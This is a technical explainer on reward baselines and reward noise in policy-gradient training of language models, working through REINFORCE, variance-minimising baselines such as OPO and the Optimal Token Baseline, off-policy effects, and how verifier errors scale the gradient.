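# Reward noise and baseline estimation in policy-gradient training of language models

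## Policy gradients, rewards and baselines in language-model training

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms in which a program samples actions from an adjustable probability distribution, receives a numerical reward, and shifts the distribution so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Developers of language models use these methods late in training to push a model toward responses that people prefer or toward correct answers. Most versions subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the model's average reward, to make the updates less erratic. That average is hard to estimate because a training step samples only a few responses per prompt and the program that scores them makes mistakes.

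### One response, one score

A language model generates a response to a text prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a distribution that depends on everything before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. A model with parameters θ therefore defines a distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. This distribution is called the policy in reinforcement learning.

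A response is normally scored only when it is complete. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) therefore argued in *Back to Basics* for treating the entire response as a single action, whereas earlier practice had treated each token as an action. The mathematics below follows their approach.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), scores come from a reward model, a second neural network that developers train on human comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives the standard method. Hired labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The developers then fitted a network that outputs one number per response, treating the difference between two numbers as the log odds that a labeler prefers the first response to the second. Because the fit depends only on differences,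 adding 100 to every score would not change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the developers set it by shifting the scores until human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Judging whether a reward of 2 from such a model is good or bad requires knowing what rewards the policy usually gets.

The other source of reward is a program or model that checks correctness. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this. Its RLVR dataset has roughly 30,000 prompts, about half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with a checkable constraint. For a grade-school mathematics problem, the verifier compares the last number in the response with the stored answer. A match receives 10 points and anything else receives 0. Many later systems use 1 and 0 instead. For programming tasks, the check is usually a test suite, as *DéjàQ* (2026)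 notes. In *Lecture 3* of his RLHF course, Lambert points out that both settings run the same policy-gradient algorithms and differ only in where the reward comes from, so one derivation covers both. Many trainers also deduct a penalty when the policy drifts from its starting point. When that penalty is part of the reward, r below includes it.

### The REINFORCE gradient

Training aims to raise the expected reward for a prompt, which is the sum over all possible responses of probability times reward:

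J(θ) = Σ π(y|x) r(y)

Nobody can enumerate the responses, so the gradient of J (the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest) has to come from samples. Differentiating term by term gives

∇J = Σ ∇π(y|x) r(y)

which is no help yet, because ∇π is not a probability distribution and one cannot sample from it. The way out is the chain rule for logarithms, ∇log π = ∇π / π, or equivalently ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting,

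∇J = Σ π(y|x) r(y) ∇log π(y|x) = E[r S]

Here S stands for ∇log π(y|x), which statisticians call the score function. It is unrelated to the score a reward model assigns. S has one entry per parameter and points in the direction that makes response y more likely. Because the gradient is now written as an expectation over responses sampled from π, a trainer can estimate it by sampling responses, multiplying each one's reward by its S, and averaging the results. This estimate is noisy but unbiased.

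Williams (1992) published this estimator under the name REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. His version is slightly more general because it allows the reward to be random, so the same prompt and response can earn different rewards on different occasions. The derivation still holds with r(y) replaced by its mean for that response. REINFORCE therefore performs gradient ascent on the expected value of whatever the scorer returns, including any errors.

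### Subtracting a baseline

Now subtract a number b from the reward. The difference r − b is the advantage, and the estimator becomes (r − b) S. Its expectation is E[r S] − E[b S], so the question is what the second term amounts to. If b does not depend on the sampled response, it comes out of the sum:

E[b S] = b Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = b Σ ∇π(y|x) = b ∇ Σ π(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. That gradient equals E[S], so subtracting a constant baseline from the reward doesn't change the expected gradient, even if the baseline is far too high or far too low.

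The baseline b can also vary from prompt to prompt, or be random, such as an average of other rewards, provided that it is independent of the response it is applied to, given the prompt and the current parameters. Then E[b S] = E[b] E[S] = 0. Williams stated the condition in this form. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) phrases it as independence between the baseline and the reward of the same response. This is slightly weaker than the condition the proof uses, because a baseline could vary with the wording of a response and still be independent of its reward, in which case E[b S] need not be zero.

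The baseline does change the spread of the estimates. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the policy has a single parameter θ that sets the probability of A to p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Then S equals 1 − p when the model produces A and −p when it produces B. If p = 0.8 and the scorer gives 3 to A and 2 to B, the expected reward is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8.

| | Probability | S | Reward | r S (no baseline) | (r − 2.8) S |
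|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| Response B | 0.2 | −0.8 | 2 | −1.6 | 0.64 |
| Mean | | 0 | 2.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Variance | | | | 0.7744 | 0.0576 |

Both estimators average 0.16, the exact gradient. The standard deviation falls from 0.88 to 0.24. Averaging over more samples would achieve the same, but it would take more than thirteen times as many responses. (The expected reward is a good baseline here and not the best possible one; the variance-minimising choice is a separate calculation.)

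In the table, sampling B without a baseline produces an update of −1.6, which lowers θ and makes the worse response more likely. Sampling any response with a positive reward makes that response more likely, and A prevails only because it is sampled often enough and has a somewhat higher reward. Williams described this as a kind of biased random walk with a real chance of settling on the inferior output. With a baseline between the two rewards, both possible updates make A more likely. Williams had no theory for choosing among baselines, but he reported that in simulations an adaptive baseline could greatly speed up convergence and sometimes changed the qualitative behaviour.

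How much variance matters for language models is debatable. Ahmadian and colleagues suggested that it is a smaller problem there than in classical reinforcement learning, since a pre-trained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible continuations. While training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, they varied a setting of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm) that trades variance against bias. The setting with the most variance and no bias produced the highest reward, and reward fell steadily as they moved away from it. This is evidence against accepting bias to reduce variance, but not against baselines, which add no bias and which the method they recommended relies on. Their rewards also came from learned reward models. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that variance is higher where rewards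 are sparse and each sample receives 0 or 1, as is usual in RLVR.

### The proof needs on-policy samples

The step from Σ π ∇log π to Σ ∇π works only if the responses come from the same policy whose log-probability the trainer differentiates, in which case training is on-policy. Training is off-policy when the responses come from a different distribution μ, called the behaviour policy, such as an older copy of the model. The average of S is then Σ μ(y|x) ∇log π(y|x), which need not be zero.

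In the two-response example, suppose the samples come from an older copy of the policy that produced A with probability 0.6, while the current policy produces it with probability 0.8. The average of S is now 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.2, so the baseline changes the expected update. With no baseline, the expected update is −0.28, which has the wrong sign. With a baseline of 2.8, it is +0.28, which has the right sign but is almost twice the true gradient.

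An appendix to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes an attempt to apply REINFORCE to samples from a distribution other than the policy, with the mean reward of those samples as the baseline. The policy soon learned to write low-reward text. A higher baseline helped because raising the baseline b adds a term that pushes down the probability of every sampled response, in proportion to the increase. When the samples come from the policy itself, that term averages to zero.

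A standard correction is to multiply each sample by the importance weight π(y|x)/μ(y|x), which turns an average over μ into an average over π and restores E[S] = 0. In the example, the weights are 4/3 for A and 1/2 for B, so the two contributions to the average of S become +0.16 and −0.16 and cancel. PPO and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, a later method popular for reasoning tasks) use such ratios, but they apply them token by token and clip their effect to keep updates stable, so the contributions cancel only approximately.

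Almost all large training runs are off-policy to some degree. *Tulu 3* describes generating responses and updating the model at the same time on separate processors, with each update using the second-latest batch. Lambert reports that trainers commonly take between one and four gradient steps on each batch, so the policy has already changed by the second step. Even with identical parameters, the software that generates text and the software that computes gradients assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Lambert considers perfect synchronisation technically impossible. The departures from on-policy training are often small, however. In the PPO runs of Ahmadian and colleagues, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, which they took as a sign that training was close to on-policy. The gap between 0.6 and 0.8 in the example is deliberately large. For most runs,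 it seems fair to treat the baseline's neutrality as a good approximation, though the approximation gets worse as the samples get staler.

### Two meanings of "the true return"

The observed reward r is the number the scorer returns. The intended reward r* is the score that a judge would give if it assessed what the designer wants without error. The difference r − r* is reward noise. It is random if nothing about the response predicts it, and systematic if it correlates with some feature of the response, such as its length.

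The difference is probably not small. The labelers who supplied InstructGPT's training comparisons agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The project's reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%. Some of that disagreement must come from differences in taste, so these figures don't measure error directly, but no reward model fitted to such data will track a single clear intention. Verifiers have a firmer standard to check against, but they can still fail to recognize a correct answer in an unexpected format.

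Since nobody can observe r*, experimenters sometimes build a stand-in for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared "proxy" reward models with a fixed "gold" one that replaced the human annotators. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then declined. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" for the regime in which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. Purely random noise would not, in expectation, produce such a decline, since it would give the policy no feature to exploit.

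People use "the true return" for two different expected rewards. One is the expected observed reward V, the mean score that the actual scorer would give the policy's responses to a prompt. Williams noted that this quantity is well defined but unknown to the learning system. It is unknown because the trainer sees only a few samples. The other is the expected intended reward, the mean of r*, which is unknown because the scorer errs.

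Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 40% of the time, and the verifier wrongly rejects a quarter of the correct solutions and accepts no incorrect ones. The expected intended reward is 0.40, but the expected verifier reward, V, is 0.30. A trainer who samples four responses has a 24% chance of getting zero reward on all of them, and might conclude that the model cannot solve the problem. With four thousand responses, the average reward would be close to 0.30, but sampling more would not correct the gap from 0.40, because the verifier would still reject a quarter of the correct solutions.

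An on-policy baseline estimates V, which is the right target for reducing variance because the baseline is subtracted from observed rewards. Using 0.40 instead would not correct the verifier's mistakes. By the proof above, baselines of 0.40 and 0.30 give the same expected gradient, and the wrongly rejected solutions still receive a reward of 0.

### Where baselines come from

Three estimates of V are common. The group mean, used in GRPO, is the average reward of all G responses sampled for the prompt in one training step, including the response being evaluated. The leave-one-out mean, used in RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), averages only the other G − 1 rewards, so it meets the independence condition exactly. A learned value model, the usual choice in PPO, is another neural network that predicts the expected reward from the prompt and the text written so far.

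## Which baseline minimises variance, and what a wrong one costs

On-policy, a trainer can subtract any fixed number from the rewards without changing the expected gradient, so the reason to prefer one baseline over another is how widely the individual estimates scatter. The variance of the estimate (r − b) S, summed over all parameters, is the mean of its squared length minus the squared length of its mean:

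Var(b) = E[(r − b)² ‖S‖²] − ‖∇J‖²

Here ‖S‖² is the sum of the squared entries of S. The second term does not contain b. Expanding the first gives a quadratic in b:

E[r² ‖S‖²] − 2b E[r ‖S‖²] + b² E[‖S‖²]

Setting its derivative to zero yields the variance-minimising baseline, and completing the square yields the price of using any other fixed number:

b* = E[r ‖S‖²] / E[‖S‖²]

Var(b) − Var(b*) = (b − b*)² E[‖S‖²]

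So b* is a weighted average of the rewards. A response with a large ‖S‖² would move the parameters a long way, so its reward gets more weight.

Dayan derived the variance-minimising baseline for the case of two possible actions in 1990. Weaver and Tao extended the analysis to long sequences of decisions in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013), first presented in 2001. Later papers usually cite them together with a 2004 article by Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter.

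Dayan's solution weights each action's reward by the probability of the other action. In the earlier two-response example, A earns 3 with probability 0.8 and B earns 2 with probability 0.2, so b* = 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. With this baseline, the variance is zero because both responses produce an update of exactly 0.16. E[S²] is also 0.16, so for a baseline equal to the expected reward, V = 2.8, the formula gives an excess variance of (2.8 − 2.2)² × 0.16 = 0.0576. With no baseline, it gives 2.2² × 0.16 = 0.7744, which matches the earlier table.

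### Why trainers use the expected reward instead

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, wrote the gap between the two baselines as a covariance:

V = b* − Cov(r, ‖S‖²) / E[‖S‖²]

V and b* are equal when the reward is uncorrelated with the squared length of the score. As training makes good responses more probable, their scores tend to get shorter, so the covariance becomes negative and V exceeds b*.

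With only two possible responses, the gap can be large. If the rewards are 1 and 0 and the model succeeds with probability p, then V = p but b* = 1 − p. Once p exceeds two thirds, subtracting the expected reward gives more variance than subtracting nothing. A language model spreads its probability over a vast number of right and wrong responses, so the correlation is presumably much weaker there, though how much weaker has to be measured.

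The baseline b* is harder to compute than V. V requires only the rewards, but b* also requires ‖S‖² for each response, and training software normally computes one gradient for a whole batch without forming the individual scores.

Weaver and Tao studied an agent that acts indefinitely, collects a reward at every step, and credits each action with later rewards, shrunk by a discount factor per step. They proved that as this factor approaches 1, the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward. They checked this on a system with three states, making 300 gradient estimates for each combination of baseline and discount factor. The best baseline rose from about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4 to nearly the average at 0.99. The theorem does not apply when a language model receives a single score for a finished response, because that corresponds to what Weaver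 and Tao call the immediate-reward problem.

### Small errors are cheap

Take the mathematics problem from the previous section, on which the verifier's reward averages 0.30. Suppose that right and wrong responses have the same average ‖S‖², measured in units that make it 1. Then b* = V = 0.30, and the mean squared length of the estimate is 0.21 + (b − 0.30)². (Subtracting ‖∇J‖², the same constant in every row, would give the variance.)

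| Baseline | Mean squared length | Share of the possible reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.30 | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.2325 | 75% |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 89% |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 100% |
| 0.40 | 0.22 | 89% |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0% |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | worse than none |

A baseline that is off by 50% still achieves three quarters of the possible variance reduction, because the fraction lost is the square of the relative error. The reduction disappears entirely only when the error reaches 100%.

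The benefit of a baseline depends on how far the rewards are from zero. On a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.05 without a baseline and 0.0475 with the best one, a difference that would hardly be noticeable in training. At a 95% success rate, the figures are 0.95 and 0.0475, a twentyfold reduction. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, and if it shifted every score up by 100, the figure without a baseline would rise by an amount on the order of 100², nearly all of which even a crude baseline would remove.

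An error in the baseline adds more variance for long responses, because the factor E[‖S‖²] grows with length. The score of a response is the sum of the scores of its tokens, and on-policy the scores of different tokens are uncorrelated, so their expected squared norms add up. Averaging over a batch reduces the added variance. *OBLR-PO* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) shows that for a baseline independent of the sampled response, the covariance of a batch's gradient is that of a single response divided by the number of responses. The paper's batches held 128 prompts with eight responses each, which divides the added variance by 1,024.

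Errors in the baseline do more harm off-policy, because they shift the expected gradient in proportion to their size, and averaging over more responses does not reduce this shift.

### Weighting by length: OPO

In *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (OPO), Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) approximate b* without computing gradient norms. S is a sum of token gradients. They assume that these gradients are roughly orthogonal, so that ‖S‖² is the sum of their squared norms, and that the norms all follow the same distribution. Then ‖S‖² is proportional to the length of the response, and b* becomes a length-weighted average of the group's rewards. If two correct responses have 1,000 tokens each and two wrong ones have 2,000 and 4,000, the plain mean is 0.5 and the OPO baseline is 2,000/8,000 = 0.25.

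To test the baseline, they fine-tuned a model on long worked solutions and then trained it on mathematics problems with rewards of 1 and 0. Each batch had 256 questions, with eight responses per question and a maximum of 24,000 tokens. Both arms were exactly on-policy. The scores below are averages over the last five checkpoints. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

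| | Before RL | GRPO | OPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, pass@1 | 94.80 | 95.10 | 95.26 |
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 66.04 | 67.96 | 68.50 |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 46.88 | 50.21 | 50.00 |
| AIME 2024, pass@16 | 83.33 | 83.33 | 84.00 |
| AIME 2025, pass@16 | 83.33 | 81.33 | 85.33 |

The two methods differ in pass@1 by about half a point or less, and GRPO scores higher in one of the comparisons. The four-point gap in the last row is a little more than one problem on a 30-problem exam. The GRPO arm also divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the baseline. Hao and colleagues found a larger effect when they compared on-policy with slightly off-policy GRPO on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. On-policy training raised AIME 2025 pass@1 from 36.21 to 38.37, although the off-policy arm also had clipping and a small entropy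 term.

### Weighting by uncertainty: the Optimal Token Baseline

In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave each token position its own baseline. They were trying to prevent training collapse, in which the model learns normally for many steps, then its gradient norm surges and its scores fall.

The calculation for one group of responses has three steps. First, each token gets a weight that stands in for its squared gradient norm:

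w = 1 − 2π(y) + Σ π(v)²

Here π(y) is the probability the model gave to the token it produced, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model chose between two tokens, one produced at probability 0.99 has a weight of 0.0002, and one produced at probability 0.1 has a weight of 1.62. The formula is the exact squared gradient with respect to the logits, the network's final outputs before they become probabilities, and needs no backward pass. Second, the weights are added up from the start of the response to position t, giving a running total W that Li and colleagues call realized energy. Third, the baseline at position t is the average of the group's rewards weighted by W. (When a task pays rewards along the way, only those still to come are counted.)

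Suppose a group contains one correct response and one wrong one. If their totals at token 100 are 10 and 30 respectively, the baseline there is 10/40 = 0.25. If their totals at token 600 are 60 and 40, the baseline there is 60/100 = 0.6. The group mean is 0.5 at every token.

The word "optimal" in the name depends on several approximations. The exact solution contains products of the gradients of different tokens, which take too much computation. Li and colleagues replace them by assuming that gradients within a response point in broadly similar directions, whereas OPO assumes that they are orthogonal. Li and colleagues' assumption cannot hold literally on-policy, because each token's score averages to zero given the preceding text, so the inner products of different tokens' scores also average to zero. Their derivation also assumes that the energy still to come is about equal across the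 group. Even then, it produces a mixture of the energy-weighted average and the plain mean, and the method drops the mean. Support for the method therefore has to come mainly from experiments.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on single-turn mathematics and Qwen2.5-7B on problems where the model could write and run Python in up to five turns. Training was on-policy, with a batch size of 128, groups of 16 responses and a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. The table gives peak scores, averaged over 32 samples per problem.

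| Method | AIME 2025, single-turn | AIME 2024, single-turn | AIME 2025, with Python | AIME 2024, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.31 | 31.35 | 18.54 | 27.60 |
| RLOO | 24.38 | 28.96 | 20.10 | 25.00 |
| OPO | 27.29 | 35.31 | 20.83 | 29.90 |
| b* with the logit weights | 30.10 | 33.13 | 21.15 | 30.63 |
| SimpleTIR | – | – | 26.67 | 37.91 |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 30.31 | 37.29 | 28.13 | 41.46 |

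These gaps are much larger than those in the OPO experiment. RLOO is the most informative comparison, since it too only subtracts a baseline. But most of the competing runs collapsed early, so a peak score partly reflects how long a run lasted before collapsing. SimpleTIR, which discards invalid responses, lasted longer and came closest to the new baseline's score. The new baseline performed about as well with groups of 4 as with groups of 32, and the smaller groups cut token use by 66% in the single-turn setting and 68% with Python.

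The experiments cast doubt on OPO's length rule. Responses of equal length varied widely in energy, and longer responses within a group tended to have less energy. When Li and colleagues replaced the logit weights in their own method with length, training collapsed early. However, they used the logit weights to measure energy, so the first two findings depend on how well those weights approximate it.

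A third variant, OBLR-PO, applies the b* formula to every sample except the one being scored, as RLOO does with the plain mean. After 60 steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, it reached 55.0% on AMC23, a set of competition problems, against 47.5% for GRPO and 42.5% for RLOO. On Qwen3-8B-Base, RLOO beat OBLR-PO by 55.0% to 47.5%. Huang and colleagues also adapted the learning rate to the estimated noise, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of the baseline alone.

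### Monitoring variance without knowing the true return

A trainer can measure the scatter of gradient estimates without knowing V, let alone the expected intended reward. The open-source training library verl, which Li, Hao and Huang all used with their colleagues, has built-in metrics for this. verl's documentation page *Optimal Token Baseline (OTB)* defines three quantities for a batch of N responses:

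- Signal strength is the squared length of the batch's average gradient.
- Total power is the average over responses of the squared advantage times the response's summed logit weights, as a stand-in for the squared length of its gradient.
- Pure noise is total power minus signal strength, divided by N − 1. It estimates the variance of the batch's average gradient.

The gradients in the two-response example are simple enough to do this exactly. Suppose a batch of ten contains eight copies of A and two of B.

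| Baseline | Signal strength | Total power | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.0256 | 0.8 | 0.086 |
| 2.8 (V) | 0.0256 | 0.0832 | 0.0064 |
| 2.2 (b*) | 0.0256 | 0.0256 | 0 |

The ranking of the three baselines depends only on the sampled responses and their rewards. In a real batch, the signal strength would also vary slightly with the baseline, because the sampled proportions would not exactly match the probabilities.

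The numbers are rougher for a language model. Li and colleagues show that the logit weight is proportional to the squared gradient of the network's last layer, and they assume the same holds for the other layers. The constant of proportionality is unknown, so if the signal strength comes from real gradients and the total power from the proxy, their difference mixes two scales. Its change over a run is therefore more informative than its level. A rise is worth watching for because, in Li and colleagues' runs, high gradient variance coincided with a surge in the gradient norm, followed by collapse. The metrics don't measure whether the rewards are right, since a systematic scoring error can produce a steady gradient.

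To record the metrics, verl users must enable an extra output, the sum of squared token probabilities, and disable fused kernels, which don't expose the logits.

### Is variance the right target?

Chung and colleagues argued that a baseline affects training through more than gradient variance. They used pairs of baselines, b* + ε and b* − ε, which give equally noisy gradients because variance is quadratic in b with its minimum at b*. If variance were all that mattered, both baselines should train equally well.

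They compared such pairs on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of a few actions and receives a reward. The three actions paid 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy initially chose the best one with a probability of about 0.6%. In the 15 runs plotted for each baseline, b* + ½ always led to the best action. With b* − ½ and with b* itself, some runs settled permanently on the action worth 0.7. No run failed with the expected reward V as the baseline, but learning was slow.

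A low baseline causes the random walk that Williams described, in which the agent reinforces whatever it samples. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most advantages negative and shifts probability toward actions the agent has not just tried. Variance measures the size of these random updates but not their direction, and the direction matters because the next samples come from the updated policy. Chung and colleagues also proved that for some three-action problems the minimum-variance baseline can lead to permanent failure, while another baseline with higher variance succeeds with probability 1.

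*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) turned this into a convergence theory. Without a baseline and with positive rewards, unlucky samples can drive the probability of inferior actions toward 1 so fast that the agent may never sample the best action again. With V as the baseline, the policy reaches the best action almost surely, and the expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates, because the updates get smaller as the policy concentrates. If the agent in the two-response example produced the inferior response B 99% of the time, V would be 2.01 and the advantage of B would be −0.01, a slight push away from B. Without a baseline, sampling B would produce a push of 2 toward B. The variance is unbounded in both cases, so Mei and colleagues concluded that the baseline helps by making updates less aggressive.

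These theorems concern natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient so that the step for a sampled action is divided by that action's probability. An action with probability 0.01 gets a step 100 times as large, and this division makes the variance unbounded. Language-model trainers generally use ordinary gradients with an optimiser such as Adam. Chung and colleagues note that the ordinary gradient has bounded variance in their two-action example, and they prove a convergence result for it. The argument that variance cannot explain the benefit of baselines therefore does not carry over to language-model training. The theory of Mei and colleagues also assumes a separate parameter for every action, one sample per update, the exact value of V, and a learning rate that depends on quantities that are unknown when rewards are noisy.

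Chung and colleagues also saw qualitatively similar behaviour with ordinary policy gradients and in multi-step tasks. In a language model, averaging over a large batch weakens the effect, but each prompt contributes only a handful of responses. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, point out that a mean over 4 to 16 responses falls below the true expected reward about half the time, which inflates every advantage in the group. They raised low group means to a fixed threshold when training Qwen3-8B to grade solutions, and reported better transfer between mathematics and coding. The change also prevented wrong answers from receiving positive advantages, so less aggressive updates are only one possible explanation for the improvement. They present Mei and colleagues' result as a finding about large-scale language-model training, which goes further than the theorems. A cleaner test would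 repeat the bandit design on a language model, with baselines set equally far above and below b*, so that variance could not explain any difference between the runs.

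## How reward noise enters the gradient and the baseline

A scoring error affects the gradient by changing the advantage of the misjudged response and the baseline of every other response in the group, since that baseline averages over the wrong score. The effect on training depends on whether the error is the same for all responses to a prompt, varies independently across responses, or correlates with some feature of the text.

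### The parts of an observed reward

An observed reward is the sum of five parts:

r = m + q + c + ε + f

- m is the mean intended reward of the policy's responses to the prompt.
- q is the quality of this response, meaning how far its intended reward lies above or below m.
- c is error shared by all responses to the prompt, such as a reward model's leniency toward a topic.
- ε is independent error, which averages zero and has no relation to the response.
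- f is error tied to a feature of the response, such as its length. Its average over the policy's responses belongs to c, so f also averages zero.

The expected observed reward V is therefore m + c. Suppose that m = 2 for some prompt, and that the reward model is 3 points too generous on this prompt and prefers long answers. Four responses might score as follows:

| Response | Quality | Independent error | Length error | Observed reward | Minus group mean |
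|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (short) | +1 | +0.4 | −0.5 | 5.9 | +0.9 |
| 2 (long) | 0 | −0.2 | +0.5 | 5.3 | +0.3 |
| 3 (short) | 0 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 4.1 | −0.9 |
| 4 (long) | −1 | +0.2 | +0.5 | 4.7 | −0.3 |

Subtracting the group mean of 5 removes m and c together, so scoring every response too high by the same amount has no effect on the advantages. The other errors remain, and they give response 4, the worst of the four, a higher advantage than response 3. If the reward model scored both responses many times with fresh independent errors, their average scores would be equal, because the length error would recur every time and exactly offset the one-point difference in quality.

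Multiplying by the score function and averaging over samples gives the expected gradient:

E[(r − b) S] = E[q S] + E[f S]

The independent error adds variance but no bias, because E[ε S] = E[ε] E[S] = 0. E[q S] is the gradient of the expected intended reward, and E[f S] is a bias. This equation holds for the leave-one-out baseline. The group mean used in GRPO includes the response's own reward, so subtracting it cancels 1/G of that reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that subtracting the group mean keeps the direction of the expected gradient and multiplies its length by 1 − 1/G.

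### What a perfect baseline would save

Leave the feature-linked error aside for now. Let σ_r² be the variance of the intended reward among the policy's responses to a prompt, and σ_ε² the variance of the independent error. An observed reward then has variance σ_r² + σ_ε². A leave-one-out baseline averages G − 1 such rewards, so its variance is smaller by the factor 1/(G − 1). The two variances add, because the baseline does not contain the reward it is subtracted from:

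E[(r − b)²] = (σ_r² + σ_ε²)(1 + 1/(G − 1))

If the size of the score function is unrelated to the reward, the mean squared length of the gradient estimate is this number times E[‖S‖²]. A perfect baseline, equal to V, would leave σ_r² + σ_ε². The possible saving is therefore a fraction 1/G of the total, whatever the noise level. With σ_r² = σ_ε² = 1:

| Group size G | Leave-one-out baseline | Perfect baseline | Saving |
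|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 25% |
| 8 | 2.29 | 2.00 | 12.5% |
| 16 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 6.25% |

For G = 8, the independent error accounts for 1.14 of the 2.29, with 1.00 coming directly from the response's own reward and 0.14 through the baseline. A better estimate of V can remove only the 0.14 and an equal amount that comes from real differences in quality among the other seven responses. Removing the independent error from the rewards would cut the total by half. Averaging several scores for each response removes part of this error.

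The eight baselines in a group are computed from mostly the same rewards, so their errors are correlated. The errors still mostly average out across the group, because each one multiplies the score function of a different response, and those score functions are independent with mean zero.

When responses share a reward error, aiming the baseline at intended instead of observed rewards can increase the mean squared advantage. *Shrinking the Variance* notes that a fixed baseline adds its squared distance from V to the variance of the rewards. In the four-response example, the mean intended reward is 2 and V is 5. If the observed rewards have variance 2, the mean squared advantage is 2 with a baseline of 5 and 2 + 9 = 11 with a baseline of 2, because the lower baseline leaves the shared error in every advantage. The exact variance-minimising baseline b* also follows the observed rewards, because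 it is a weighted average of them.

### Verifiers and the signal factor

A verifier that only accepts or rejects cannot add the same amount to every reward. It can only give 1 to a wrong response or 0 to a right one. Let the false-positive rate ρ₊ be the share of wrong responses it accepts, and the false-negative rate ρ₋ the share of right responses it rejects. If errors depend on nothing except whether the response is right, a right response earns 1 − ρ₋ on average and a wrong one ρ₊. With r* equal to 1 or 0, both cases fit one formula:

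E[r | r*] = ρ₊ + κ r*, where κ = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

Statisticians call κ Youden's index. It equals 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, the expected observed reward is V = ρ₊ + κp. Its variance is V(1 − V), as El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) note in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, because the observed reward is still 0 or 1. Subtracting V from the formula above leaves the centred signal:

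E[r | r*] − V = κ(r* − p)

The false-positive rate now appears only inside κ. Random verifier errors shrink the expected gradient by the factor κ and leave its direction unchanged.

On a hard problem with p = 0.2, a strict verifier with ρ₊ = 0.05 and ρ₋ = 0.40 gives κ = 0.55 and V = 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.16. The centred signal is 0.44 for a correct response and −0.11 for a wrong one, compared with 0.8 and −0.2 for a perfect verifier.

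The baseline is hard to estimate here because the average of seven other rewards has a standard error of √(0.16 × 0.84 / 7), or about 0.14, which is nearly as large as V. In 30% of cases the verifier rejects all seven responses, so the baseline is 0.

The variance of one observed reward is 0.1344. Real differences between right and wrong responses contribute 0.0484 of this (κ² times p(1 − p)), and the verifier's unpredictable errors contribute the other 0.086. A perfect verifier would raise the variance to 0.16 but also strengthen the signal. Precision depends on the variance divided by the squared signal, which is 0.16 with a perfect verifier and 0.1344/0.55² = 0.444 with this one, so the trainer needs about 2.8 times as many responses for equal precision. Knowing V exactly would reduce the number of responses needed by one eighth, while a perfect verifier would reduce it by almost two thirds.

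### Does random noise change the result or only the speed?

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO training on a single prompt as a continuous flow of probability between right and wrong responses. Its direction depends only on the sign of κ. The share of wrong responses falls toward zero if κ is positive, rises toward one if κ is negative, and does not move systematically if κ is zero. The paper tests this prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B on Python programming tasks with artificially corrupted rewards. Validation accuracy rose when κ was positive and fell when it was negative.

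In this model, any positive κ eventually leads to perfect accuracy, but noise can greatly slow the approach. The share of wrong responses after t steps eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect verifier, but only in proportion to 1/t if there are any false negatives. Cutting errors to a tenth then takes ten times as many steps, rather than about three times.

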